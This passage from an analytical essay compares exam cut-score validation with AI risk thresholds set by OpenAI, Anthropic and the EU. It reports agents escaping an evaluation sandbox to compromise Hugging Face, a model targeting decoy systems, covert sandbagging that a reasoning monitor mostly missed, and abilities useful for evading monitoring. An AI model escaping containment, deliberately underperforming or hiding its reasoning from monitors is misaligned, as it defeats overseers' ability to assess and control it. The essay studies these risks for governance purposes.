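| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the third test, Astra reached the cut-off only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. This is a sensible precaution when testing for dangerous capabilities, but it means training a model to refuse more often can raise its score.

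OpenAI set most of its cut-offs at the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the virology questions, Anthropic used the experts' average, 22.1 percent, so a model that scored 25 percent would have reached Anthropic's cut-off and missed OpenAI's. The fourth cut-off is based on only 12 experts, two or three of whom scored above the 80th percentile, so another 12 might have given a noticeably different figure.

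For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts about where to set the cut-offs for its newest tests, and called the task difficult. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a protein affect the protein's function. The cut-off is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. The survey is fairly close to a standard-setting panel, and the spread of the experts' answers would show how precise the 0.60 cut-off is.

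### The first model treated as High

In cybersecurity, the decisions of 2026 depended much less on stated numbers. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into practice systems, had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High.

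In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, following the approach Anthropic had taken with Claude Opus 4. A 49-point rise in capture-the-flag scores over three months made that reasonable. But the precaution didn't require any particular score, and the framework doesn't say what capture-the-flag score would count as High, so a score of 76 percent could have been well above the threshold or well below it.

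OpenAI later retired two tests it had used to assess High capability, including its internal capture-the-flag exercise, because models were scoring near the maximum. The High and Critical decisions therefore used different tests. Unless someone links the old tests to the new ones, as equating does for the nursing exam, nobody can tell how much more capable a model that just reaches Critical is than one that just reaches High.

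### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. The announcement included no scores or cut-off. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

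The designation came on September 1, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for it:

- Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws.
- It did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and used two previously unknown ones along the way.
- In tests run by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

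The perfect score is the weakest of these. Astra got it even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the test can't show whether the model has just reached the threshold or far exceeded it. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, the model failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from memory and succeeded with that. The newer set of 20 addressed this problem well because its flaws became public after the model's training data ended.

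The expert tests seem to have been decisive, because they come closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI concluded from its investigation "all together" that Astra was Critical, and it had not published beforehand what result would settle the question. Even the expert evidence falls a little short of the threshold, which requires flaws of every severity in many critical systems, because OpenAI described success against only one browser and one operating system. Whether that is enough depends on how similar well-defended systems are, which is a question for specialists. With a dangerous model, it makes sense to act before the evidence meets every part of the threshold.

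The designation also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so the company had less reason to exaggerate the danger than to understate it. The finding is therefore more credible than a clearance based on equally vague criteria would be, although a Critical label also advertises the model's power.

OpenAI's framework was less ready than its testing. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On August 18, 2026, when Astra was already suspected of having reached that level, OpenAI was still promising a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI was therefore deciding what the Critical level required when it already had a model that would have to meet those requirements, which invites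 the same suspicion as Anthropic's late revision of CB-2.

### What the Hugging Face incident can test

In July 2026, during an evaluation of their cyber skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they were supposed to work, and compromised Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation scored them. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

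The Critical threshold is supposed to mark the point where a model needs strict safeguards during development. If models below that point attack a real company during development, the threshold may be too high. In testing terms, such an attack would be external evidence of a false negative.

The models' High rating may still have been correct, because the harm was far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that the framework is designed to prevent. The attack also doesn't show that Hugging Face was a "hardened" target or that the strategy was novel, and the Critical wording requires both. The sandbox might have been so weak that a much less capable model could have escaped it, in which case the incident is stronger evidence about the sandbox than about the threshold.

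OpenAI's account partly supports this last reading. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterward, that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the safeguards were good enough but didn't cover the work in which the agents escaped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes another test, in which OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own safeguards on an attack it already understood, and the next one may differ.

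Since the event, OpenAI has required the expanded monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) of models "of Sol capability or higher". Because Sol is a High model, this in effect moves one of the development safeguards down from Critical to a point within High, as a board might lower a cut score after learning what happened to people who scored below it. The new line is easier to apply than the written thresholds because it refers to an actual model. But "Sol capability" still needs a test to define it, and a model could match Sol in programming while falling behind it in attacking networks.

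The incident also shows that a capability threshold leaves out part of the danger. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation the agents had been running, adding decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56 percent of the trials that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. So Astra, rated Critical, was less likely to misbehave in this way than Sol, rated High, and a rule based only on capability puts the two in the wrong order for this risk. But OpenAI cautioned in a September 9 note added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that models may recognize when they are being tested.

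### Outside tests, and scores a model could fake

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before its release, and the system card summarizes its findings on monitoring. Companies watch for misbehavior partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. The institute found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take a person under 4 minutes. When the models were told to follow a rule about what their written reasoning could contain, Astra obeyed in 93 percent of cases and Sol in 48 percent.

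The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether Astra does so. It also ran out of time to complete its tests of longer, more independent work. These results affect how far anyone can trust a low score, though they don't bear directly on where the cyber threshold should be.

OpenAI tested this by instructing models to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent when told to. When OpenAI also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra if it sandbagged covertly. Nobody has reported that Astra sandbags without being told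 to.

The possibility of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, doesn't weaken the Critical designation in cybersecurity, because a model can't fake a successful attack on a browser. It does weaken the findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, since both depend on the model having done its best. The framework's remedy is to test in a way that overcomes sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

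### A fivefold speed-up in AI progress

Unlike the other thresholds, the self-improvement threshold depends partly on the speed of progress, which is one of its two Critical criteria. If an improvement like that from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, the framework's example, took 20 weeks in 2024, the threshold is reached when such improvements take four weeks and the company can keep up that pace for several months. The other criterion, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", is meant to give earlier warning, but the framework doesn't specify a test for identifying one.

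Critics object that both signals come too late. A model that outperforms the best human researchers can already transform the field. If "several months" means six, a fivefold speed-up will have produced 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace by the time anyone can confirm it.

The critics also doubt that anyone can measure such a speed-up. Nobody has defined a generation of models precisely enough to say that two steps are equal, and even the best available measurements of progress are rough. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level. Its 95 percent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a 3.2-fold range. According to the critics, errors of this size might hide a fivefold acceleration.

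A rough calculation suggests that they are partly right. An interval whose top is 3.2 times its bottom means that the estimate could be off by a factor of √3.2, or about 1.8, in either direction. A speed-up compares two such estimates, one from 2024 and one from now. If their errors are independent, the comparison could be off by a factor of

1.8^√2 ≈ 2.3

A measured speed-up of five would then be consistent with a true speed-up between about 2.2 and 11. Researchers could be confident that progress had accelerated, but not that it had accelerated fivefold. In practice the range would probably be wider, because Epoch AI's estimate draws on years of results, while the threshold concerns a few months. The estimate also covers only the first stage of training, and many recent gains have come from later stages, which are harder to measure.

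### Anthropic's twofold criterion

Anthropic sets a lower threshold for AI research, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In September 2026 the company concluded that this had not happened. OpenAI found in September that Astra had not reached even the High level in self-improvement. That level concerns how much help each researcher gets, not the overall pace of progress.

Anthropic's lower threshold gives an earlier warning. After six months at twice the old pace, a company has made a year's worth of progress, compared with two and a half years' worth at five times the pace. But the objection about measurement is stronger against Anthropic's criterion than against OpenAI's. With an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a measured doubling would be consistent with no acceleration. To rule out a true doubling, researchers would have to measure a pace below about 0.9 times the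 old one (2 / 2.3), so progress would have to appear to slow down. A measured speed-up below about 2.2 would be enough to rule out a fivefold one.

Anthropic can see its own experiments and may be able to measure its pace more precisely than outsiders can, so this doesn't show that its conclusion was wrong. But the strength of that conclusion depends on how precise its measurements are. As with the laboratory trial of novices, the useful figure is the largest speed-up that the data can't exclude.

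A threshold of two will produce more false alarms, and one of five will miss more of the early acceleration. If missing it is much worse than pausing needlessly, two is easier to defend. The case for five in particular is harder to see. The framework justifies having a threshold on the grounds that OpenAI's oversight might not keep up with much faster progress, but it offers no evidence that oversight would still work at four times the 2024 pace and fail at five.

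One proposal would replace the speed-up with a test result. A developer would halt when an independent body found that a model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two months. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts, so the cut-off has some connection to the ability people are worried about. The proposal's supporters admit that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. The test would also be expensive, because testers would need many two-month tasks and would have to pay people to do them for comparison.

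### Changes by December 2026

By the end of the year, OpenAI relied less on thresholds alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. It had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. When precautions apply to every frontier model, it matters less whether a particular one is just above or just below Critical, which helps if nobody can measure the difference well.

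OpenAI also proposed thresholds for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability levels. The first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which became harder with Astra.

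They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, and it would put every model on one scale, which the cyber tests don't do.

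Perplexity's link to danger is much less clear. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different capabilities. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't check them. For a cut-off to mean the same thing at every company, an independent evaluator would have to run all the models on the same text and then find the perplexity at which monitoring begins to fail.

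## The EU's computing-power threshold for general-purpose AI

The European Union already has a single threshold for every developer, based on the computation used to train a model instead of the model's performance. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion. Providers of models above the threshold have to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. They also have to follow the transparency and copyright rules for all general-purpose models.

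### The standard behind the number

Under Recital 111, part of the law's preamble, a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities are at least equal to those observed in the leading models. This definition is the performance standard, and 10^25 FLOP corresponds to the cut score.

The standard is unusual because it depends on how capable other models are. A bar exam with such a standard would test whether a candidate matches the year's best lawyers, not whether she can serve a client. A model can drop out of the category because other models have overtaken it, without becoming any less dangerous. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the category will change over time, partly because society may adapt to more capable models. Such adaptation is a good reason to release older models from the duties, but someone would have to check that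 defenses have improved against each danger.

### Contesting the presumption

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the burden of proof is on the provider. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the duties apply.

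Orrick also points out that the notification may be due before training ends, when the provider has no finished model to test and its best evidence about capabilities may not exist yet. The provider could compare the planned model's design with those of existing models, as Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest in the study discussed below, but that is much weaker evidence.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers factors including the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

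### Where 10^25 came from

The threshold changed tenfold in the last days of negotiation. In a note dated November 28, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a second test for models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The note's explanation of the proposal gives no reason for either figure.

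Negotiators met on December 6 and, according to Agence Europe, settled the rules on general-purpose models within the first 22 hours, despite pressure from France, Germany and Italy to replace them with codes of conduct. The resulting law set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations and made the number of business users one of the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk.

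TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that the Commission told journalists the threshold was meant to capture the leading models of the day, but that lawmakers hadn't discussed whether it would cover GPT-4 or Gemini, two of those models. If so, nobody in the negotiations had made the most obvious check on whether the threshold would work as intended.

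This is very little procedural evidence by the standards of a licensing exam. The official explanations give the threshold's aim but don't show why 10^25 serves it better than 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, could say only that the threshold "was likely established" to capture the most advanced models at the time. The centre began its own study of these technical questions after the December deal.

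*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) calls the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds arbitrary and without scientific grounding. "Arbitrary" goes too far if it means that nobody had a reason for choosing them, but the criticism that they lack scientific grounding seems fair. Elected lawmakers have the authority to decide how much risk to accept, which supports the policy assumption. But they can't settle by agreement the descriptive assumption that models above 10^25 FLOP have the capabilities described in the recital.

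### A precise measure of the wrong thing?

Developers can measure training computation in two ways. The first multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieve. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster of that size passes the EU's line in about 18 days:

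10^25 / (16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.5 million seconds

The second method multiplies the number of active parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), and then by six. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.6 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A developer that gets 8 × 10^24 by one method might therefore get 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, so the choice of method could determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it. Erben and colleagues recommend averaging the two results. The total also depends on what counts as training. The recital includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, while Erben and colleagues would exclude it if other developers could reuse the data.

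These errors are small compared with the tenfold gap between the two thresholds that negotiators considered, 10^25 and 10^26, but measuring computation precisely doesn't show which threshold is better.

Internal evidence would have to come from consistency among the judgments about where to set the threshold. The Council's Presidency wanted 10^26 in November 2023, and negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 again. Growth in training computation accounts for most of the difference between their recommendation and the law. The computation used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of 8 to 11 in the 18 months after the deal, so 10^26 in mid-2025 was about as high relative to the largest training runs as 10^25 had been in December 2023. Growth does not explain the change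 during the negotiations, which took less than two weeks.

American lawmakers have preferred the higher figure. *Beyond Training* (2026) recounts that President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold and below California's. If California took its number from the executive order, the match doesn't independently support 10^26. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing a threshold. A threshold above the current frontier covers only models whose new capabilities are hard to predict, but models at the frontier may already be dangerous.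 A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious choice but may burden developers unnecessarily.

### Does more computation mean more capability?

Under Recital 111, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. There is good evidence that training computation partly meets this standard. Among 231 language models in Epoch AI's data, those with larger training runs had lower perplexity. According to Erben and colleagues, however, computation predicts average results across many tasks only weakly, and results on individual tasks unreliably. This is a serious limitation because the dangers that worry regulators often come from particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software.

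Even a strong correlation between training compute and capability would support a threshold of 10^24 or 10^26 operations as well as it supports 10^25. To judge the 10^25 threshold, regulators need to know which models it misclassifies.

One likely error is including too many models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He wrote that many had already spent over $10 million on a training run but very few had spent $100 million. Anthropic has an interest in where the threshold is set, but later estimates support his prediction. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their figures ranged from 25 to 2,007. The range is too wide to plan with, but even the lowest figure exceeds the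 10 to 20 models that they think the threshold should single out. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. These are forecasts, and the list of models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish would be better evidence.

The line can also miss capable models, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons acknowledged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less of it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, an eighth of the number Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. (The number of chips doesn't give the total without the training time and speed.)

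Smaller models have improved in the same way. At one time, only models with about 34 billion parameters could solve 80 percent of the problems on a standard test of school mathematics. Researchers later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 percent by training it further on good synthetic data, which added only about 2 percent to the computation used in its original training. Erben and colleagues caution that small models still lack larger models' ability to reason across many subjects.

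Much of the recent progress in AI has come from training done after the main run. DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the computing for R1, its step-by-step reasoning model, on this later stage, and the gains were disproportionately large. If a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run and the later stage makes up 20 percent of the total, the total is 7 / 0.8, or 8.75 × 10^24 FLOP. The model may reason far better than others with a main run of the same size, but it is still below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

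A model can also do better after release if it uses more computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* points out that this computation does not count toward the threshold. Erben and colleagues think that is right for a rule aimed at developers, since the companies that use a model often decide how much computation goes into its answers. But it means users can get much more out of a model without any change in its legal status.

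### The case for a first filter

The strongest defense of the threshold is that regulators need a measure they can use before a model exists. A developer can estimate its training computation from its plans, and Erben and colleagues think that one to three weeks before the main run begins, it will usually be certain of crossing the threshold. Test results come later, depend on how well the testers prompt the model, and can be misleading if the model deliberately underperforms. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) adds that a qualitative test with several parts would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them, but it also urges lawmakers to choose the metric carefully.

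Supporters see computation as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely, and don't claim that it measures danger. Dangerous models that the filter misses can still be designated. This claim is more modest than a licensing board's and needs less evidence. Many false alarms are acceptable if the examination that follows takes few resources and clears harmless models.

The EU's threshold is only partly a filter for choosing which models to examine further. Providers of models above it must examine them, for example by running evaluations, but they must also meet other duties unless they win an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it learns enough about the model to act. Using the threshold as a filter therefore still requires evidence that few dangerous models fall below it.

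Regulators may also have trouble verifying the computation that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to do this. About 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments to inspect records there. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported computation. This could catch a developer that underreports, but it would also flag one that has become more efficient, and it will become less reliable as efficiency varies more.

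### Changing the number

The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but sets no deadline. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability should fall as developers learn to reach that level with less computation, while one meant to mark the frontier should rise as the largest training runs grow.

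Erben and colleagues chose to tie the threshold to the most advanced models, which matches the recital's definition. They recommended a threshold of 10^26 and reviews twice a year, compared with every three years for the nursing exams. Frequent reviews make sense because, if the computing power used in the largest training runs keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, that growth will offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in 17 to 20 months.

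Part of their argument is that 10^25 would capture more models than the regulator could examine properly. Standard 11.16 would forbid a licensing board from reasoning this way. The EU has a stronger case for it, since a standard defined by the most advanced models is already partly a ranking. But the number of dangerous models doesn't depend on how many staff the Commission has. If the aim is to control risk, a shortage of examiners is a reason to hire more or to examine the most worrying models first, and only a weak reason to exempt the rest.

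The Joint Research Centre published this study in October 2025 as one of six by outside experts, with a notice that the studies did not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text still sets the threshold at 10^25.

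Any future review of the threshold will have more evidence about models above it than about models below it. Providers of the models above it must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the Commission. If many of those models are harmless, the Commission will learn this and have a reason to raise the threshold. Evidence for lowering it would have to come from models below it, whose providers don't have these duties unless the Commission designates them. A medical board has the opposite problem because it sees only the doctors it passed.

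## What the cases share and what evidence an AI threshold could have

The EU published almost nothing about why it chose 10^25 FLOP, but most testing programs couldn't explain the exact position of their cut scores either. The table compares the seven sets of testing cases with the three AI thresholds.

| Case | Claim | Strongest evidence | Weakest link | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing panels | Doctors who pass know enough to practice | Outside panels following a documented method | Panelists followed false data as readily as true data | The program's own committee |
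| Kentucky tests and teacher examinations | Students are proficient; new teachers know enough | Several methods applied to the same tests | The methods gave very different cut scores | Teacher committees and the state board in Kentucky; researchers for the teacher tests |
| National school assessment | Students are Basic, Proficient or Advanced | A respected test and a documented panel | Cut scores changed with the kind of question | Federal auditors and national academies |
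| Doctors' later performance | Higher scorers give better care | Years of patient records | The results fit almost any cut score | Researchers, some from the exam's own organization |
| Police and teacher tests in court | People who pass can do the job | Success at job tasks above and below the line | Little evidence about people just below it | Federal judges |
| Texas graduation test | Graduates have mastered the essentials | Teachers' review of the questions | The reasons for choosing 70 percent | A federal judge |
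| Nursing exam | New nurses are safe to practice | Equating and surveys of the job | No evidence about nurses who failed | The exam's own board, every three years |
| Anthropic | A model could seriously help make a weapon | Trials comparing people with and without the model | Unexplained cut-offs | Company leaders; outsiders check only the procedure |
| OpenAI | A model is High or Critical | Successful attacks on well-defended software | No result stated in advance that would settle the question | An internal group, with some outside testing |
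| EU | A model matches the most advanced ones | A link between computation and average ability | No published reason for 10^25 | Researchers advising the Commission |

The evidence about a measure is usually better than the evidence about the threshold set on it. The nursing council can keep its scale steady from year to year, and developers can measure training computation fairly precisely. Neither fact is evidence that the current threshold is better than a slightly higher or lower one.

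In half of the cases, the main reviewers belonged to the organization that set the threshold. The national school assessment had the most persistent outside critics, and they found the most problems. They could show that one cut score differed by 56 points depending on the type of question because they could recalculate it from the panelists' judgments. Nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate its uplift cut-off of 2.8.

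### Where AI models differ from candidates

Kane wrote about tests for people, so applying his three kinds of evidence to AI models extends his argument, and the extension has limits.

The nursing exam has hundreds of thousands of candidates a year, while a developer has a handful of new models. It can't plot later harm against hundreds of scores, or compare a crowd just above the line with a crowd just below it. It can, however, give one model the same test a thousand times. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain why this helps less than it seems to. Classical test theory, an early statistical model of exam scores, assumes that

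score = true ability + random error

Random errors average out to zero, so repeated testing gets closer to the true ability. AI models also make errors that don't average out. Their scores shift with the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding text, and Jo and Wilson add a term to the equation for each. A thousand runs with one wording measure very precisely how the model handles that wording, but a developer has to vary the wording to measure the ability.

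In both fields, outcome data come mostly from one side of the cut score. Medical boards see outcomes only for the doctors they passed, and developers learn most from the models they left unrestricted. If safeguards prevent an attack, nobody can tell whether the model would have been dangerous without them. Developers also can't wait for the outcome that matters most, because it might be thousands of deaths.

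AI also changes much faster. Scores on OpenAI's hacking exercises nearly tripled in three months, a twelfth of the nursing exam's review cycle.

The last difference is that state boards license nurses, while AI companies mostly set thresholds for products they sell. Experts dislike this arrangement. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 379 specialists in government, business, academia and civil society to rate 98 statements, and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The table gives their average agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

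| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The top two statements had the highest agreement in the whole survey, and the bottom one had the lowest. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so its results aren't an endorsement of them. These answers also don't help anyone choose between two cut-offs.

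### Procedural evidence: who decided, and when

Companies publish very little of this now. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, giving Anthropic 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Cohere, which scored lowest, 8 percent. A company that matched the best practice found at any of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

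The results on thresholds were among the worst. No company documented how it decided what level of risk to tolerate, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside advice on that decision. Eight of the 12 scored 10 percent or less for stating thresholds as numbers. The researchers found that xAI had put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have had a good reason for the change, but outsiders can't know without a record of that reason.

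Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, so a company could set its capability threshold far too high and still do well. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. They also discussed their scores until few disagreements remained. As with a licensing panel, their final agreement doesn't show that they would have agreed independently, and a one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI isn't meaningful. To their credit, they published the reasoning behind all 780 scores.

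A developer or regulator could do the same for a threshold by publishing:

- the panelists' names, qualifications and employers, and any money they receive from AI companies
- the description of the dangerous ability that the panel worked from
- the cut-off for each test, the reasons for it and the date the panel fixed it
- every later change, with the reason and the person who approved it

For AI thresholds, the description of the ability needs the most work. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) collects complaints that companies define their thresholds too loosely for outsiders to check. It proposes that standards bodies draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the component abilities that lead up to a dangerous one. Panels at different companies would then be judging the same thing. Members of New York's panel for its first revised teacher test could not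 do this because nobody had defined the job. A common list would not settle where to set the threshold, just as states that share a bar exam still choose different cut scores.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, argue from their experience at Pattern Labs that experts should settle a threshold while they design the test, rather than after the results are in. Disagreement at the design stage can improve the test, but once the results are in, the people arguing already know which threshold would delay a product.

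*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a standard, with 28 criteria for how developers should report standardized tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For full credit on one of them, a developer must state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether it chose those scores before or after running the test.

Their hypothetical example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates average 60 percent. The developer registers with an outside party beforehand that a score below 60 is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability. A score of 60 or more is only weak evidence that the model has that ability, because answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. The developer would then test further. A single test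 can therefore have a threshold for ruling a danger out without having one for ruling it in. Anthropic gave its virology tasks both thresholds, but didn't treat a score above the upper one as decisive.

McCaslin and colleagues would also let a developer leave hazardous details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report that it has seen them. Anthropic could do this with its confidential list of capabilities. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, though, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria and still set its cut-off in the wrong place.

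Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account of current practice, recommends some separation between the people who test a model and the people who build it. That is worth doing, but both teams still work for the same chief executive, so an outside panel would be a stronger protection.

### Internal evidence: two panels and a score of 26

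Suppose that a developer has 40 hacking tasks and a capability threshold that reads "can break into a well-defended company network without human help". It recruits two panels of security specialists who have no contact with each other and asks each panel how many tasks a model at the threshold would complete. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The Angoff method may work badly for AI thresholds. Nurses on a panel have supervised beginners, but no specialist has worked with many barely dangerous models. Models also fail tasks that people find easy and complete ones that people find hard. The contrasting-groups method would probably work better. Panelists would sort real models by records of what the models did, without seeing their scores.

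One panel's judgments give a cut-off of 24 and the other's give 30. The mean is 27, and the standard error of that mean is half the difference between the panels:

(30 − 24) / 2 = 3

A new model completes 26 tasks, which is one point, or a third of a standard error, below the combined cut-off. It crosses the threshold under the first panel's cut-off but not the second's. An accurate report would therefore call the result undetermined.

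Even this understates the uncertainty. Two independent panels will land on the same side of the value that many panels would center on about half the time, so the range from 24 to 30 has only an even chance of including it. The model's score is also uncertain. If the 40 tasks are a sample of the many that the developer could have used, a model that completes 65 percent of them has a standard error of about

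√(40 × 0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 3

The two errors combine to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 tasks.

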